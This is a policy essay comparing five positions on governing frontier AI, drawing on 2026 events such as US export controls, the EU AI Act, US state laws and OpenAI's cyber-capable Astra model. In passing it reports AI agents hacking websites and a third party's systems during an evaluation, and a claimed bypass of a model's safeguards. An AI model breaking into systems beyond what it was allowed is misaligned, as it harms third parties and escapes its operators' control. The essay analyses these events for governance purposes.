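In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

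A leader who believes this sees an enormous prize and little shared danger, so building AI seems right regardless of what China does. But it is doubtful that victory brings safety. An accident in an American laboratory would harm Americans even if their country had won, and the leading side has already had some failures. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

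Trump was more open to rules in November. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" to China. He claimed that China had no comparable limits. He was wrong, because China's rules for public generative AI services have been in force since 2023, although it is less clear how much they slow its developers.

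His condition also allows more restraint than it seems to, because it concerns America's position relative to China. An agreement under which both countries slowed equally would satisfy it, and so would many domestic rules. If Chinese developers are about four to seven months behind, which is the British estimate for open models, a one-month safety test before each release would leave the United States ahead, especially since research could continue during the test. Requiring companies to protect their weights from theft would help preserve the lead.

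Ten days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would mean he rejects international rules but could still accept strict American ones. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, instead quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would mean he rejects strict rules from any source. In both reports, he also opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

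Chinese leaders have presented themselves as more cooperative than the United States, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew a similar contrast from the Shenzhen talks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). In Shenzhen he called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

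China gives up little by making these statements. The country that is behind gains most when the country ahead slows down, and a call to stop "guarding against each other" is also a call to end American chip controls. If both governments fear accidents, such talk may still help each believe that the other does too. But a government that planned to cheat would say the same things. An offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence of sincerity, and neither of Xi's reported statements contains one.

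The United States has been acting as though China will develop AI in any case. Days before Trump's speech, it moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Such controls can delay a rival, but Ball thinks earlier ones led China to invest more heavily in making its own chips. Once Chinese data centres run on Chinese chips, American officials will no longer be able to use sales records to estimate China's computing power.

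## What does each position imply for regulating frontier AI?

Chip controls concern only whether a country may withhold the means of building AI from others. Regulating frontier AI also requires deciding who may train the most capable models, who may release their weights, who must be told about accidents, and who checks that developers follow the rules. Mitcham, von Schomberg and their critics write mostly about technology in general or national codes of ethics, so much of what follows is inferred from their positions and is not their own policy advice.

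### State control

If a state has full authority over technology, no company should train a frontier model without its permission. The government would license large training runs or carry them out itself. It would seldom allow anyone to publish weights, because it could never recall the copies. It could withhold models and chips from foreigners for any reason it found sufficient. Developers would report incidents to the government, which would decide whether to warn anyone else. Government agencies would check compliance, partly in secret. Mitcham does not ask for any of these measures, which are closer to the nation-state governance that von Schomberg contrasts with markets and responsible innovation, and to Strauss's wise city.

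The United States acted this way for about two weeks in June 2026, days after Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department required a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the country or to any foreign person inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

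The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

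The same government has avoided controlling what developers do at home. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most capable models for national security risks. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, describes the vetting as voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must devise classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models qualify as "covered frontier models". An American company can therefore train and release a model without federal permission, yet a government order can cut off its foreign customers in an evening.

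Chip controls withhold technology more systematically. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting round limits by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 such chips. That is enough to run nearly forty copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, at twenty chips each, but far too few to train a frontier model.

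The November rule also removes an export classification for AI model weights. That classification was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration announced in 2025 it would not enforce. The classification was unused when Anthropic received its order, so a government can evidently withhold a model without a standing rule about weights.

A state can only control companies within its power. The US Commerce Department cannot withdraw a Chinese open-weight model, and foreign customers who lose an American model may turn to a Chinese one. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that removing the best American models from foreign use so abruptly showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme.

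Defenders of state control have two replies. First, a state can exert control well beyond its borders when others depend on its technology, and the chip rule still applies to American chips after they leave the country. Second, withholding technology can be worthwhile even if it only delays others. If a government needs three weeks to repair its networks, a four-month lead over foreign developers is enough. This second reply fits the reason the official gave Axios, but it supports only a short delay for a stated purpose, not the permanent exclusion of foreigners.

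### National capacity without autarky

A government that wants only secure access has less reason to require licences for training models. Developers could train them under ordinary law, and the state would pay for shared computing and skilled staff so that its hospitals did not depend on a single supplier. It would generally welcome open weights, since no supplier can switch off a copy that a hospital already holds. These are inferences, but Edler and his colleagues do reject policies meant to make other nations dependent. That rules out withholding chips or models for commercial advantage, but not in self-defence.

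The same concern with dependence implies that developers should report incidents to the public services that rely on their models, including services abroad. March and Schieferdecker's advice that governments need their own technical experts also applies to checking compliance. A health ministry that can't test a foreign model has to rely on the seller's claims about its safety.

The order to Anthropic showed the danger of dependence. Foreign users lost Fable when Americans did, but had no vote in the country that gave the order. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy and urged their governments to act.

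The November chip rule creates a less visible dependence. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the chips are for qualifying users headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo may therefore have to wait for permission that an American competitor in the same city does not need. The US government gives a security reason, the risk that chips will end up in China, but the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which the argument from capacity cannot support.

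The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package is the clearest official expression of the capacity position. According to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), it contains two legislative proposals (a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act), an open-source strategy, and a plan for digital technology in energy. Neither proposal is binding unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

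Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing sites combined, and €2 billion over seven years for open source. Most of these sums are investment the Commission hopes to attract, not money it has. Open source would get at most a fiftieth of any other amount, although software that anyone can run and repair is among the cheapest protections against a supplier leaving. If the final laws reserved public contracts for European-owned companies, as some governments want, the package would move some way toward state control.

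Capacity programmes could make frontier AI more dangerous. Protection from accidents depends heavily on the least careful developer, so ten countries that each train a frontier model to escape dependence would add ten developers that could cause an accident. Most public services, however, need only the ability to run, test and replace a model, and neighbouring countries can share what they do build. This approach is weakest for cyber defence, because last year's model can read hospital scans but may miss a software flaw that an attacker finds with this year's.

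### Responsible innovation in an open economy

Under von Schomberg's approach, a frontier AI developer would discuss the purpose of a large training run with the people it will affect before starting it. Before publishing weights, the developer would consult people such as hospital managers and the programmers who maintain widely used software, and would change or drop the plan if they raised good objections. Because von Schomberg prefers openness, withholding models or chips would require justification. Incident reports would be public where possible so that outsiders could learn from them, and independent researchers would check developers alongside the regulator.

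The EU's AI Act combines this approach with state authority. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test for and reduce serious dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

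Companies from any country may sell in Europe if they comply with the Act, and the Commission can ultimately order a dangerous model off the market. Companies, academics and civic groups helped write the code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's duties, and this collaboration is close to von Schomberg's method. But they were discussing how to limit risks, and the Act still lacks the positive aims he wants.

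In the United States this kind of regulation has come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

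All three laws let the company decide whether to train and release a model. Outsiders can criticise a published safety framework, but the company need not respond, so the laws provide the openness that responsible innovation calls for but not the mutual responsiveness. California's law also includes a capacity measure, since it set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Congress may override some of this. Pillsbury, another law firm, mentions a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

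In its statement on the June order, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is a stronger power than California's law contains. Anthropic had just lost its customers, so it had an obvious interest in asking for fair procedure. Still, the proposal would give von Schomberg's approach a way to reach a decision when the participants disagree, which it currently lacks.

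Deliberation may be too slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Settling the important thresholds before any model reaches them would partly solve this problem. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and the framework required it to strengthen safeguards when its Astra model approached the highest cyber risk level in 2026. OpenAI wrote those thresholds itself. Outsiders could have helped write them in 2023 without delaying Astra, although they would have been setting limits for abilities that no one had yet seen.

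### A shared global resource

On the view that frontier AI belongs in some sense to everyone, an international body would license the most dangerous training runs and leave other developers alone. It would encourage developers to release the weights of safe models and would itself decide whether to release those of dangerous ones. No state could withhold models or chips on its own, and the body might have to ration chips when they were scarce. Every government would be told of serious incidents, and international inspectors would check both companies and states. Held's tests support global decisions about severe cross-border risks, but the licensing body and chip rationing are inferences.

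Existing United Nations institutions do much less. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss it. Neither can license a developer or inspect a data centre. They treat knowledge about AI as a shared resource but leave the models and chips with their current holders.

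An international body with real powers would face objections about enforcement and consent. If it refused a licence to an American company, it would need the American government to enforce the refusal, and President Trump has rejected international regulation of AI. The company's employees and customers could not vote the body's officials out. If each country had one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion.

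States can give an international body some force by writing its decisions into their own law. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no army, but it inspects nuclear sites in countries that have accepted its safeguards. Elected parliaments could ratify an AI treaty limited to a few grave dangers, which would give it a democratic basis in their countries. They would probably also insist on a right to withdraw, and a government is most likely to use that right when the body forbids something the government badly wants.

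National governments and AI companies, like global bodies, make decisions that affect people who never consented to their authority. A patient in Nairobi did not elect the officials who withheld Fable or the executives who decide when to release the next model. An international body with a weak mandate could still represent her better than either group does, but only if Kenya has a real say in its decisions.

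### Multipolar governance

Under Mikhailovsky and Seredkina's multipolar architecture, each government would decide who may train frontier models on its territory. It would presumably also decide whether to allow open-weight releases, unless a release could cause serious harm abroad. It could bar foreign models that conflicted with local norms.

Withholding is harder to fit into the scheme. A government might keep a dangerous model at home to protect people, but chip controls let one power influence who else can develop AI at all. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina want no single centre to dictate to the others. Governments would need to tell one another about incidents that could cross borders. National regulators would do most of the checking, and joint inspections would cover the shared minimum.

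The British government has proposed something similar. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
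2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know of them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered other countries the institute's help with testing. The compact is still a proposal. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept commitments that Britain has not yet put into law for its own developers.

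The guardrails set a shared minimum that each country could carry out in its own way, so the compact is the closest of these initiatives to a multipolar agreement. But the second and third guardrails draw on the same ideas of openness and outside scrutiny as responsible innovation, and Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. China could not easily sign an agreement that made this a condition. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that global guardrails need both China and the United States to take part. Since none of the four guardrails mentions elections, Britain could leave that phrase out without weakening them.

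A minimum that every major power accepts may be too weak to change anything. The guardrails concern developers and their systems, and none provides for inspecting a government that hides its own project. However, governments can begin with duties that require little agreement about values. The Chinese and American governments would both want to know about a flaw that lets attackers shut down hospitals. A duty to report such flaws by a strict deadline would protect hospitals better than a long declaration about the purposes of AI, although a government might still conceal flaws that its own spies were using.

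### The five positions compared

The table summarizes these answers. An asterisk marks those that an author in the debate gives, at least in general terms, and the rest are inferences.

| Position | Who may train the most capable models? | Who may release weights? | May a state withhold models or chips? | Who must hear of incidents? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control | Developers with a state licence | Developers with state permission | Yes | The home government | State agencies |
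| National capacity | Anyone within the law, with public support for local developers | Developers, with encouragement | Not to make others dependent* | Governments and services that rely on the model | Public experts in each country* |
| Responsible innovation | Companies, after discussing aims with the people affected* | Developers, after consulting the people at risk | Rarely, since the economy should stay open* | The public, where this is safe | Regulators and independent researchers |
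| Shared resource | Developers with an international licence, if the model is dangerous | Developers, or an international body if the model is dangerous | Not on its own authority | All governments | International inspectors |
| Multipolar governance | Whoever each government allows* | Whoever each government allows, unless serious harm could cross borders | For safety, but not to dominate | Other governments, if harm could cross borders | National regulators, with joint checks on the shared minimum |

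### A model rated critical for cyber risk

In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed Astra's development in August. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company voluntarily told the government about the delay.

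The government then reviewed Astra under a framework that may give officials up to 30 days of access before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell what the review tested or what would count as failing.

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and faced no active defenders, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. It is much better evidence of what an attacker might do with stolen or published weights, because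 someone who holds the weights can train the safeguards away.

Suppose a company in one state has finished a model like this and has not yet released it. Supporters of state control would have the home government take over the decision about release. The government would require the company to guard the weights and would let its own agencies and power companies use the model first. Nothing in this position would stop the government from also using the model to spy on other countries. Those countries could ask for access, but they would have good reason to hurry their own projects or try to steal the weights.

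On the capacity view, the home state may keep the model within its borders in self-defence, but self-defence does not justify withholding fixes for the software flaws the model finds. If hospitals everywhere use the same flawed software, a German hospital can fix it without making an American one less safe. Other states would build testing institutes and negotiate access to the model for their cyber defenders. The company would warn the foreign services that depend on its products.

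Responsible innovation puts more of the burden on the company, which would involve software maintainers and operators of essential services before deciding on a release. OpenAI did some of this with Astra. It limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, planned to give defenders wider access later, and was reporting two unknown flaws to the affected software's maintainers. But OpenAI chose the testers itself, and Von Schomberg's approach would give defenders a say in that choice. Public money could help hospitals that have no one to install the repairs.

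If frontier AI were a shared resource, the company would submit the decision to an international body, and the home state would give up its veto. No such body exists, so for now the nearest substitute would be for the home state to act as a trustee, consulting other governments and explaining its decision in public. A secret review does not meet that standard, even if the reviewers are competent.

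Under a multipolar arrangement, the home state would regulate a model by its own norms, but it would warn the other powers and let them check the safeguards, and they would decide whether to admit the model. AISI's work shows that a foreign government's experts can test an American model, but Britain is a close ally and depended on the company's cooperation. The United States would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors a version with the safeguards disabled, since it fears that version could be used as a weapon. It might let them try to break the safeguards on the public version, which would reveal something about how customers could misuse the model but little about what would happen if it were stolen.

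None of the five positions supports publishing this model's weights now. Even people who regard AI as a shared resource have to count protection from attack among the things humanity shares. All five positions would require the company to guard the weights and let someone else test the model before release. Every position except the strictest version of state control would also require the home state to pass on warnings and repairs. Even a selfish government has reason to do so, because attackers can reach its networks through suppliers abroad.

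The duty to report should begin before a model goes on sale. In what became known as the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems during a cyber evaluation, and the company paused some training for two weeks to improve its security. The EU's rules apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, and an accident of this kind can happen before then. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using models internally. This helps California but gives no notice to a foreign government whose hospitals might be the next target.

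The positions disagree most about who may use the model and who decides when to lift the restrictions. That dispute will matter less once open models match Astra's September abilities, which could happen between January and April 2027 if they stay four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in hacking ability, so the wait may be longer. Either way, a foreign hospital benefits from the delay only if it receives the repairs and has the staff to install them before an equally capable open model appears.
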